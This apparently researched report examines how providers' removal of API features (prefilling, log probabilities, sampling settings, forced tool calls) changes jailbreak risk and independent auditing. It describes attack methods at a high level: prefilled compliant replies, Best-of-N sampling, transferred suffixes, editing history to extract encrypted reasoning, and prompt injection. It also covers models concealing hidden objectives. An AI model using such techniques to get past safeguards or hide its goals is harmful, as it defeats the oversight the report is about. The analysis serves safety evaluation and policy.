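This finding comes from an automated audit, in which a version of Opus 4.5 conducted about 2,400 investigations of Opus 4.6 and scored the transcripts. In some of them, the auditor invented earlier turns in which Opus 4.6 had cooperated with something harmful. Opus 4.6 did slightly better than Opus 4.5 on this measure. The published scores are averages, so they don't distinguish rare but very dangerous help from frequent but mildly harmful help.

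Anthropic let the auditor keep using partial-turn prefilling because it can help draw out information about the model. But Anthropic told Opus 4.5, which did the scoring, that behaviour produced this way offers no opportunity for real misuse and shouldn't count towards many of the scores. The misuse results therefore describe Opus 4.6 as customers can use it, and provide little evidence about whether the model would resist a prefilled reply if someone could still send one.

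### Fixed sampling

Anthropic began narrowing its sampling settings a year before it stopped callers from changing them. In May 2025 it lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce errors in tool calls. The lower default could also remove a rare compliant opening. If the newspaper's chatbot begins its reply to a request for a limerick with "Sorry" 99.5% of the time and "Sure" 0.5% of the time, the old default keeps both words and the new one discards "Sure". But callers could set top-p back to 0.999, so the change didn't hinder an attacker who knew about it.

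That August, Opus 4.1 stopped accepting temperature and top-p together. Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the same restriction as a change that could break existing software. From Opus 4.7 onwards, the API returns an error if a caller sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value.

In August 2026, Anthropic also removed the three settings from its Python library. The library only makes requests easier to write, so the server's error, not this removal, stops an attacker.

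Anthropic doesn't explain in its release notes why it fixed the settings. Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them, but Anthropic said in a November 2026 note that changing them may leave the model's text without Anthropic's watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies writing as a model's. The note doesn't give this as a reason for the earlier restriction.

Fixed sampling settings don't stop an attacker from repeating queries. In early 2025 the API's default temperature was 1, which Hughes and colleagues used for most of their Best-of-N attack. If the default hasn't changed, an attacker can still use that temperature. But the newspaper can no longer set the temperature to 0 to make its headline sorter more consistent.

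### Tool calls and reasoning

From Fable 5.1 onwards, a request that requires a tool call, or names the tool the model must call, returns an error. Callers can still forbid tool calls or leave the choice to the model. Anthropic applied the same rule to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 later in September 2026.

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* suggests two substitutes for forced tool calls. Developers can explain in the prompt when to use a tool, and they can turn on strict tool use, which guarantees that the arguments of any call fit the required format. The guide gives no reason for the restriction.

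Withdrawing forced tool calls should weaken the function-call attack from 2024, which succeeded far less often when models could decline the call. Strict tool use still controls the format of the arguments. If that format leaves no room for a refusal, the model has to refuse before it starts the call.

Anthropic also removed or restricted the option to turn off reasoning, which it calls thinking. Fable 5 was the first model in the table without the option. On Opus 5, released in July 2026, callers could turn thinking off only at the "high" effort setting or below (effort controls how much work the model puts into a reply). Callers can't turn it off on Opus 5.5. On Sonnet 5.5, they can turn off the thinking before the first response, also at high effort or below.

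Anthropic's migration guide for Opus 5 warns that with thinking turned off, the model may write a tool call as ordinary text or show internal markup in its reply. The guide doesn't discuss jailbreaks in this context.

Some evidence suggests that the change matters for safety. In the automated tests of Opus 4.6, turning off extended thinking or setting effort to low made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic gives no figures for either effect. Users of the newer models cannot turn off extended thinking but can still set effort to low.

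Even when thinking is "always on", the model decides how much to think and answers easy queries directly, according to Anthropic's prompting guide. A harmful request that looks simple may therefore get an answer without much reasoning, especially at low effort. Fable 5.2 is an exception at high effort and above, though, where it thinks before almost every reply.

Callers can't write Claude's reasoning themselves, because the API returns it in encrypted form and rejects altered versions. This should rule out direct equivalents of the attacks in which Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of open-weight models.

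### Checks on edited conversations

Encrypted reasoning created a different problem for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some customers were using it for distillation, the training of another model on Claude's output, which Anthropic's terms prohibit without permission. The technique took advantage of the way the API handles long conversations:

1. Claude reasons about a request, and the API returns the reasoning in encrypted form.
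2. The caller sends the encrypted reasoning back with the next message, so that Claude can use it.
3. The caller also edits an earlier part of the conversation in a way that leads Claude to print the decrypted reasoning.

The history check described earlier for Fable 5.2 blocks the third step. The request fails unless the caller has told the API to discard the affected reasoning.

Anthropic introduced the check in stages. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every account.

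Anthropic also ties reasoning from four of the newest models to the account that produced it, or to linked accounts. Anthropic says this protects private information in a leaked transcript and makes it harder for distillers to move their transcripts to new accounts after a ban. Other restrictions stop callers from transferring reasoning from an advanced model to a less capable one with weaker safeguards.

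Anthropic's concern is partly about safety, since a model trained on Claude's reasoning could gain Claude's abilities without its protections against helping with cyberattacks or weapons. But the check does little against ordinary jailbreaks. Attackers can still fill a prompt with false replies, because an invented history contains no genuine reasoning to check.

Many legitimate applications shorten old messages, insert reminders or change tools partway through a conversation, and their developers may have to rewrite that code. Letting the API discard the reasoning avoids the error but can make the model write many more tokens.

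Message threads, which Anthropic introduced in beta in November 2026, might eventually help against invented replies. The server stores the conversation and the caller sends only new messages, so the provider could know which earlier replies the model really wrote. However, Anthropic presents threads as a way to make requests smaller and responses faster, and they are optional, so an attacker can keep sending a complete history.

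### Differences between providers and resellers

OpenAI did not offer prefilling, and its limits on temperature and top-p for GPT-6 apply to requests that use reasoning. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4.7 is broader. The model rejects changes to the sampling settings whether or not the caller turns on thinking, which is off by default.

Resellers can handle the same restriction differently. OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies, ignores sampling settings on Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. An attacker gains nothing from this, but a developer who sets the temperature to 0 may not notice that the setting has no effect.

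The history check also applies to Claude on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a caller can't avoid it by switching to one of them. But an old model can disappear from different services on different dates. When Anthropic retired Haiku 3.5 from its own API in February 2026, the model remained available through Amazon and Google.

Companies that host open-weight models may keep features that Anthropic has removed, such as prefilling. A host could remove prefilling too, but its customers could move to another host or run the model themselves.

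### Classifiers as an alternative

A provider can keep a feature and use safety classifiers to block harmful requests and replies. This affects harmless uses differently from removing the feature. Suppose the newspaper sorts 10,000 headlines a day and uses prefilling to fix the format. If the provider removes prefilling, every request fails until the developer rewrites the code, but the change has little effect after that. If the provider keeps prefilling and adds a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, the classifier blocks about ten of the newspaper's headlines every day.

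Once an API rejects prefilled replies, no wording will make a prefilling attack work on that model. A classifier can block even attacks that use no special features, but it makes mistakes, and an attacker can look for them by trying repeatedly.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gives figures for a related problem, prompt injection. The test hid instructions in web pages and gave an attacker ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which, with extended thinking off, at least one attempt succeeded.

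| Model | No added safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.83% | 0.26% | 0.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.20% | 1.03% | 1.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.36% | 1.54% | 2.06% |

Both sets of safeguards stopped most of the attacks that got past the model. The updated safeguards let slightly more through on every model, though on Opus 4.6 the difference was only three successful scenarios versus one. But they produced one-fifteenth as many false positives in real use. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying rates, so it is unclear how many legitimate users either version affected.

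Safeguards were less effective against a stronger attacker in a test of computer use, in which the model operates software through its graphical interface. With the new safeguards, the attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 10% of the time with one attempt and 64.3% of the time with 200. Extended thinking lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed, so some scenarios were evidently much harder than others. Anthropic expects lower rates in practice because its test was simple and favoured the attacker.

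These figures may not carry over to jailbreaks. A prompt injection detector looks for instructions in material that should contain none, but in a jailbreak the instructions come from the user, so the detector has to determine whether the request itself is harmful. Disguising the request can make this much harder, as the divided schema attacks described earlier showed.

Anthropic now uses classifiers in addition to removing request features. Opus 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, and Opus 5.5 added one for biology. Both models may also decline requests to reproduce their internal reasoning, which addresses the same threat as the history check.

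Developers can have an older model retry a blocked request. Anthropic's guide for Opus 5, for example, names Opus 4.8 as a fallback for cybersecurity refusals. This reduces the harm from false positives, because a security engineer whose legitimate question triggers the classifier may still get an answer from the older model. It also means that the classifier sometimes changes which model answers without preventing an answer.

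### Older models and open weights

Anthropic applies most restrictions only to new models, so that existing software keeps working. The old features remain available until Anthropic retires the models that support them.

Anthropic has already retired all seven Claude models on which Andriushchenko and colleagues tested their transferred suffixes, starting with Claude Instant in November 2024 and ending with Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026. But models from before Claude 4.6 still accept prefilled replies. They include Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic's prompting guide still lists as a current model, and Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic plans to retire on November 30, 2026. Somewhat newer models keep other controls. Opus 4.6 still lets users change the sampling settings, and Opus 5 still allows forced tool calls, because each came out before Anthropic removed that control.

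An attacker who wants one of these features may therefore have to use a less capable model. This limits the harm somewhat, but that model can be nearly as capable as the newer ones. For example, Anthropic introduced Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 as its best model for complex agents and coding. A provider could end access sooner by removing the features from models already in use, but this would break its customers' software without giving them a new model to justify the work of fixing it.

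These changes don't affect open-weight models. Anyone who runs such a model controls the whole sequence of tokens and the software that chooses each next token, so they can prefill the reply or the reasoning, raise the temperature, force a tool call and leave out any safety classifier. Developers can train later versions to resist prefilling, but they can't recall copies of earlier versions.

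## How the level of access changes what an attack result shows

Researchers often call an attack "black-box" if the attacker can query a model but can't see its weights. That description covers attackers with very different powers. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, use the term more narrowly, for an attacker who sees only the text of the replies and controls only the user's message. Random search, prefilling and hostile system prompts are not black-box attacks under this definition, although each needs only an API key.

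Andriushchenko and colleagues sorted their targets into three levels of access: full access for open-weight models, log probabilities for the GPT models and tokens for Claude. Token access gave them more than Luo and Han's black-box access, because they could also write Claude's system prompt and the start of its reply.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows its terms for levels of access from software testing. A black-box tester chooses inputs and sees outputs. A grey-box tester also gets some internal information, such as sampling probabilities. A white-box tester has the weights, the internal states and the gradients, and can fine-tune the model. Prefilling has no obvious place in this scheme, which mostly sorts testers by what they can see.

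### A ladder of access

It is clearer to list what the attacker can see and what the attacker can control.

| Access | Kind of power | What it adds for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or allowed | Feedback | One yes-or-no answer per query, enough to test whether a wording gets past a filter |
| Text of the reply | Feedback | Shows how the model refused or complied, which helps in revising the prompt |
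| Top log probabilities | Feedback | Can reveal small gains even when every reply is a refusal |
| All logits | Feedback | Gives a score for any target token, however unlikely |
| System prompt | Control | Puts instructions in a role the model usually trusts more than the user |
| Start of the reply | Control | Skips the point where the model would normally refuse |
| Fine-tuning | Control | Can train refusals away |
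| Weights | Both | Provides gradients and allows any change to the model or its software |

The feedback rows can be ranked, because an attacker who sees all the logits can also work out the top log probabilities. The full set of rows is only partially ordered, because feedback and control are different kinds of access. In 2024, for example, GPT-4o's API offered log probabilities and Claude's offered prefilling, and neither gave an attacker strictly more access than the other. Output schemas and forced tool calls would add more control rows.

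### One model, three scores

Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on Claude show how much control over the request can affect an attack's success. The researchers first put their whole template in the user's message, then split it between the system prompt and the user's message, and finally also wrote the start of Claude's reply. The table shows success rates on 50 requests with one attempt each.

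| Model and judge | User's message only | With system prompt | With system prompt and prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 14% | 48% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rule-based | 34% | 52% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| Claude 3 Opus, rule-based | 0% | 0% | 74% |

A tester who could write only the user's message would have reported that the attack failed on every request to Claude 3 Opus, but with prefilling, the attack succeeded on about three-quarters of the requests at the first attempt.

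The researchers also tried prefilling without the template. With GPT-4 as the judge, this succeeded on 64% of requests to Claude 3 Opus, so prefilling accounted for most of the attack's success on that model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it succeeded on only 36%, and the attack needed the template as well to reach 100%.

### What carries over from one kind of access to another

Let S(A) be the highest success rate that any attack could reach with access A, for a fixed system, set of requests and number of queries. If access A includes everything in access B, then

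S(A) ≥ S(B)

because an attacker can always ignore the extra features. A test measures only the attacks that someone tried. Apart from errors by the judge and chance variation, its result is therefore a lower bound on S.

If an attack that uses only text succeeds on 40% of requests, an attacker who can also prefill replies to the same system should be able to succeed on at least 40%. But if the text-only attack fails on every request, that result puts no upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who can prefill, or even of a text-only attacker with a better prompt.

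Luo and Han took a template and a finished suffix from Andriushchenko and colleagues' published code and sent this fixed prompt up to 15 times per request. It succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama-2-7B and 9% of requests to GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and colleagues' original search had reached 100% on both models.

The two studies used different requests, judges, system prompts and versions of GPT-4o, and the original attack had a template written for GPT-4o. The gap between their results therefore doesn't measure how much log probabilities add to the attack. But a reader who saw only the newer figures could conclude that these models resist the attack, even though the newer test left out the attack's search.

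An attacker with text-only access to one model can also use feedback from another. Andriushchenko and colleagues optimized suffixes using GPT-4's log probabilities, then sent them to Claude. Calling such an attack "text-only" describes the access to Claude but omits the access to GPT-4.

Luo and Han left the most advanced closed models out of their main study because success rates on them were close to zero in pilot runs. This is some evidence that text-only attacks from earlier research no longer work well on those models. The pilot runs provide little evidence about how well a model that still accepts prefilled replies would resist attacks that use them. If an API has withdrawn prefilling and log probabilities, a text-only test comes closer to measuring what an attacker can do, though the attacker can usually still write the system prompt and invent earlier turns.

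### From open weights to a hosted service

Someone with a model's weights can do everything listed in the table, but an attack that works on the weights may not work on a hosted service. The inequality above applies only when both attackers face the same system, and a service usually adds safety classifiers.

CASCADE mainly studies defences added to a model. Luo and Han compared 19 attacks and 15 defences, then selected combinations of defences that blocked attacks without making ordinary answers much worse. One combination uses two classifiers to check each request and two more to check the exchange after the model replies. It reduced attack success rates by an average of 94.6% on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by 92.3% on the newer GPT-5.4 mini. On GPT-5.4 mini, it also wrongly rejected 8% of 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound risky. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success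 on undefended models, so attacks designed to evade the classifiers might do better.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Mythos version lacks some of the safeguards. At launch, Fable 5 also passed certain queries about cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8, so a tester who sent it those queries might have been measuring Opus 4.8 instead.

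A service can also change under the same name, so an earlier attack success rate may no longer describe it. Fable 5 was unavailable for about three weeks after Amazon found a way to jailbreak it and the US government restricted its export, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. It returned in July 2026 with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

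Some safeguards act only after the model has replied, so they don't affect an attack's measured success rate. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each reply and gives it a priority for human review. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A jailbreak could therefore succeed in a short test and still lead Anthropic to close the account. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights faces no such monitoring.

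### How much access an audit needs

The same issue divides researchers who study audits, in which outsiders check an AI system against set criteria. Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit. They give several reasons:

- Gradients make it easier to find inputs that cause failures. Many black-box attacks are transferred from a model whose weights the attacker has, or spend many queries estimating what the gradients would show directly.
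- A limited number of queries can prove that a failure exists but can't prove that none does. Studying the model's internal workings may provide evidence of a different kind.
- An outside tester can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a request fails, the tester may not know which of them stopped it.
- Fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that the model normally doesn't show.

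They also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. To limit leaks, they suggest that auditors either run their tests through a special API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers or work at the developer's offices.

However, more access doesn't guarantee a stronger test. Gradients make better attacks possible, but someone still has to design those attacks. In the replication by Boreiko and colleagues described earlier, random search succeeded far more often than the gradient-based GCG. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and find different kinds of failure.

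In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because it provides evidence from the system under audit. Training data or source code can suggest problems, but the same data and code can produce many different models. Black-box tests are also relatively cheap to repeat, work on different kinds of model and protect trade secrets. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur say that some audits also need log probabilities or other information.

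Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor first states the claim and the acceptable rate of error, then works out what evidence the test requires. For jailbreaks, the access an auditor needs would then depend on the claim. Queries to the finished service are a reasonable test of whether its customers can jailbreak it. A claim that a model is safe to release with open weights needs tests that include fine-tuning, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it.

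Luo and Han point out that a provider may apply stricter filters to accounts it has flagged for repeated violations. An auditor who sends hundreds of harmful requests could trigger those filters and test a safer service than a new customer would get. Cen and Alur may therefore be too optimistic when they write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice.

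### What a report should state

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access and methods the auditors used. For a jailbreak test, a report should state at least the following:

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Endpoint | The provider's API, its chat website and a reseller may offer different controls |
| Model version and date | The provider may replace the model or its classifiers |
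| Settings | Temperature and reasoning can change the result; Luo and Han turned reasoning off |
| System prompt | Andriushchenko and colleagues used a safety prompt with Llama-2, while Luo and Han used none |
| Safeguards | A test with classifiers on measures the service, and a test with them off measures the model |
| Query budget | More attempts usually raise the success rate |
| Judge | Two judges gave 14% and 34% for the same attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
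| Help from other models | An attacker may have optimized the prompt elsewhere |

The query budget needs particular care because researchers calculate attack success rate in different ways. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests four times each, and 20 succeed exactly once and the other 80 never succeed. The success rate per attempt is 20/400, or 5%, but the share of requests that succeed at least once is 20%.

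Luo and Han use the second kind of measure but also count different wordings of the same attack:

ASR = (1/|D|) Σ_d max_{n,v} I(d, n, v)

Here D is the set of requests, and I is 1 if attempt n with wording v succeeds on request d, and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum means one success is enough. Attacks of a similar type all get the same total number of queries, so an attack with more wordings gets fewer attempts per wording.

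The attacks get between 5 and 80 queries per request, depending on their type, which makes comparisons between types less fair. Luo and Han therefore also report how often plain harmful requests, with no attack applied, succeed with the same number of queries. On Vicuna-7B, that rate rises from 58% with 5 queries to 98% with 80.

It also helps to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels. Luo and Han labelled samples of replies themselves, and their labels matched those of their judge, the HarmBench classifier, on 82% of replies from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. They deliberately included some experiments with doubtful verdicts, so agreement on ordinary replies may be higher.

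### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Even a complete report of this kind doesn't tell readers how much harm a jailbreak could do. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on four scores:

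- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional grade. Anthropic can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the grade is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been. An attack that succeeds on every request in a benchmark could therefore get the lowest grade if attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere.

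Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would receive a higher grade. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, even though the model's behaviour would be the same, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The grade therefore depends heavily on which existing tools the assessor counts. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor, partly because less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes, though Techzine admitted it knew few of the details. A company also has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own model a low grade, which is a reason to want outside assessors or a shared standard.

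The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a framework for grading jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0, which scores four components from 0 to 3. Two measure severity and two measure likelihood, and capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can go. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

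Neither scale has a separate score for the access a jailbreak requires. A technique that needs prefilling may be very easy to use on a model that allows it and impossible on one that doesn't. Reports should therefore give the endpoint, version and safeguards with a severity grade, as they should with a success rate.

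## What researchers lose when API features are removed

When a provider removes log probabilities or prefilling, it usually removes them for everyone. Attackers lose a tool, but so do customers who check the models they pay for and researchers who look for hidden behaviour in models.

### Measuring what a model would write

Log probabilities help a developer decide how far to trust a model. The newspaper's headline sorter is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the headlines it assigns to a section with 80% probability belong there. Without log probabilities, the newspaper would have to send each headline many times and count the answers to estimate these probabilities.

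Researchers also use log probabilities to estimate the probability of events that are too rare to measure by sampling. Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a model has memorized one of its articles. It supplies half a paragraph and checks how likely the model is to write the other half word for word. If that probability is 0.1%, the newspaper needs 693 samples for an even chance of seeing the other half at least once. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) avoids the sampling by feeding the whole passage to the model and adding up the log probabilities of the tokens in the second half. Here the sum would be about −6.9, the natural logarithm of 0.1%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses a similar calculation.

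This method needs log probabilities for text the caller supplies, and OpenAI stopped returning those in 2023. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) faced the same limit. It measures how far an AI agent's choice of action depends on information that shouldn't support it. On open-weight models, the researchers scored the action itself. On closed models, they could only ask the model whether the context supported the action and compare the log probabilities of "yes" and "no". This weaker test worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the other closed endpoints they tried rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

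### Checking which model answers

Finlayson and colleagues make the main argument for log probabilities as a means of holding providers to account. A model's last layer limits which combinations of logits it can produce, and they use that set of possible outputs as the model's signature. A customer who records the signature can later interpret a change:

| Logits for the same prompt | Signature | Likely explanation |
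|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | A new hidden prompt, or retraining of part of the model |
| Different | Different | Retraining of the full model |

In the earlier example with four tokens, the logit for "Art" always equals twice the logit for "Technology" minus the logit for "Politics". If the logits for a familiar headline changed but still fitted this rule, the last layer would probably be unchanged. If they no longer fitted it, the provider must have altered that layer or replaced the model.

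The researchers tested the idea on saved versions of Pythia-70M, a small open model. An output from one version fitted only that version's signature, not those of the versions saved just before and after it. The same test could expose a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence, although the company could escape detection by lightly retraining the model.

For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that recording the signature would cost about $500 if the API always gave the same output, and $2,700 if its outputs varied as OpenAI's did. Both estimates assume that logit bias affects the returned log probabilities. OpenAI removed that effect in March 2024 to defend against model theft, which also blocked the cheaper ways of running this check. Recording the signature from the text alone would cost about $16,000.

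Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to detect changes, which needs no logit bias. They send the letter "x", request one token, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Because these fluctuate between identical requests, they average each token's values over several requests and compare two periods:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − bᵢ|

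Here āᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average log probabilities in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. A large S suggests that something has changed.

They compared this with two text-only methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The accuracy score in the table is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would get 0.5. Costs are for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

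| Method | Accuracy score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of longer replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower cost. Log probabilities were also better at detecting very small changes, in some cases a single step of fine-tuning.

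Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly. The 37 changes are unconfirmed, so some could be false alarms, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also works only where the API returns log probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter.

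In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues infer the number format of a model's logits from a single response. Log probabilities are logits minus a shared constant, so the researchers look for a constant they can add to get numbers the format can store. In the first section's table, the log probabilities −0.33, −1.33 and −4.33 become whole numbers when you add 0.33 to each. Real formats store much finer values, but 20 log probabilities were enough to distinguish four formats. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. This method could help customers notice when a provider lowers precision to save money, though a model's weights may be in a different format from its logits.

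Customers can still check for a substituted model without log probabilities. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises by comparing the answers to set questions with stored counts of how each model usually answers. It covers models from five families, including Claude. However, removing log probabilities makes small changes harder and more expensive to detect.

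### Drawing out what a model conceals

Prefilling can get past a model's denials as well as its refusals, so auditors use it too. In the experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier, it got Claude Sonnet 4 to reveal every detail of a secret objective, as long as the model had no cover story.

They mainly studied an alternative that uses fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it gave a right or wrong answer and then honestly said which it was. The trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its hidden objectives, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. A cover story made no difference in three of the four tasks. But the training also changed the model under study, which followed the system prompt over a conflicting user instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. The researchers couldn't compare the two methods on the same closed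 model, because only Anthropic's API allowed prefilled replies and it didn't allow fine-tuning.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied concealment that developers had trained into real models. They wrote 90 questions on subjects that Chinese models censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and collected over 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. They sampled ten replies to each question and had another model count the facts that each reply stated or contradicted.

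On two Qwen3 models, starting the reply with a rephrasing of the question reduced refusals and brought out more facts, though it also increased false claims on the smaller model. Leaving out the chat template brought out more facts than any other form of prefilling. Starting the user's message instead of the reply made the models less honest, and no method removed every falsehood.

Showing the models 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions was also among the best methods, and it worked on three larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. The method needs only ordinary messages, so auditors have at least one substitute for prefilling. All five models have open weights, so the substitute may not work as well on closed ones.

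Prefilling can also mislead an auditor when it fails. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), ten prefilled openings revealed one model's hidden rule 98% to 100% of the time. With another model, several openings that should have introduced its secret word never revealed it. An auditor who tried only those openings might have concluded that the model had no secret.

Anthropic kept prefilling for its own audit of Opus 4.6, but outsiders can't repeat that part of the audit.

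### Broken code and retired models

A change to an API can interrupt research without warning. In an online discussion, one researcher described studying what models can infer about an essay's author. The researcher's code asked questions such as whether the author was male or female, and read the probability of each answer. It used logit bias to bring unlikely answers into the API's list of most likely ones, so it stopped working when OpenAI changed the API in March 2024. OpenAI had emailed some customers but made no public announcement. The researcher continued with a chat model, because its few most likely answers nearly always included the ones the study needed. The researcher had not heard of any attempted theft that the change would have prevented, but on reflection saw some value in the disclosure that led to it.

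A model's retirement is harder to work around. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) says that researchers often need logits and continued access to a model that doesn't change. Anthropic gave two months' notice that it would retire Sonnet 4.5, one of the last Claude models to accept prefilled replies. It recommends that customers move to Sonnet 5.5, which doesn't accept them.

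Customers can no longer rerun the 2024 attacks on the Claude models that Anthropic has retired. Removing features also makes it harder to compare models over time. If a prefilling attack succeeded on every request to an old model and returns an error on its successor, the API is safer, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the new model itself is any safer.

### The case for removing the features

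Providers still have good reasons to remove these features. Most customers who prefilled replies wanted a particular format, which structured outputs now guarantee. Providers often can't tell from a request whether an auditor or an attacker sent it. An attacker benefits immediately, while an auditor's finding may take months to lead to a fix, and one successful attack can do more damage than many audits can prevent.

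Log probabilities can also help someone copy a model or reconstruct a hidden prompt. For example, a competitor could use them to recover a business's confidential instructions for its chatbot. Finlayson and colleagues accept these risks but argue that they already existed and that the benefits to customers are greater. However, they didn't consider jailbreaks.

Part of the case for removing these features is hard to check, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how many customers used log probabilities or prefilling, or how often attackers did.

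### Who removal stops

Someone who wants a harmful answer from any competent model can prefill an open-weight one, so removing prefilling from a closed API stops only attackers who need something that open models can't do. An evaluator who wants to find out whether a particular closed model has hidden behavior has to test that model and can't substitute an open one.

Removal therefore affects every outside evaluator who relies on the feature but only some attackers. It may still be worthwhile, because those attackers could be the most dangerous ones. The case for removal is strongest for prefilling on the most capable models, where a single request may be enough for a jailbreak. It is weaker for log probabilities, because a suffix search can take thousands of queries and an attacker can sometimes run it on another model and transfer the result. Evaluators need far fewer queries to track changes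 to a model, since they can do it with log probabilities for one token an hour.

### Access for selected researchers

A provider could keep a feature for approved users. OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes for outside researchers, but these mainly supply free API credits. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report that both companies grant access for a particular project and require a new application for further work. Neither company publicly states its programme's rules on what researchers may publish, and participants must still follow the usage policy.

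Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects, three of which used OpenAI's programme. One of the three, Uhura, also used Anthropic's. Uhura's researchers translated two tests into six African languages and used credits from the programmes to run them on closed models. They published independently, but they saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and either company could have ended their access. Adan and colleagues rated all three projects as only partly independent for reasons like these.

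Selection can be unfair too. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps an application, and say that some applicants hear nothing back. Their account comes from informal discussions, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

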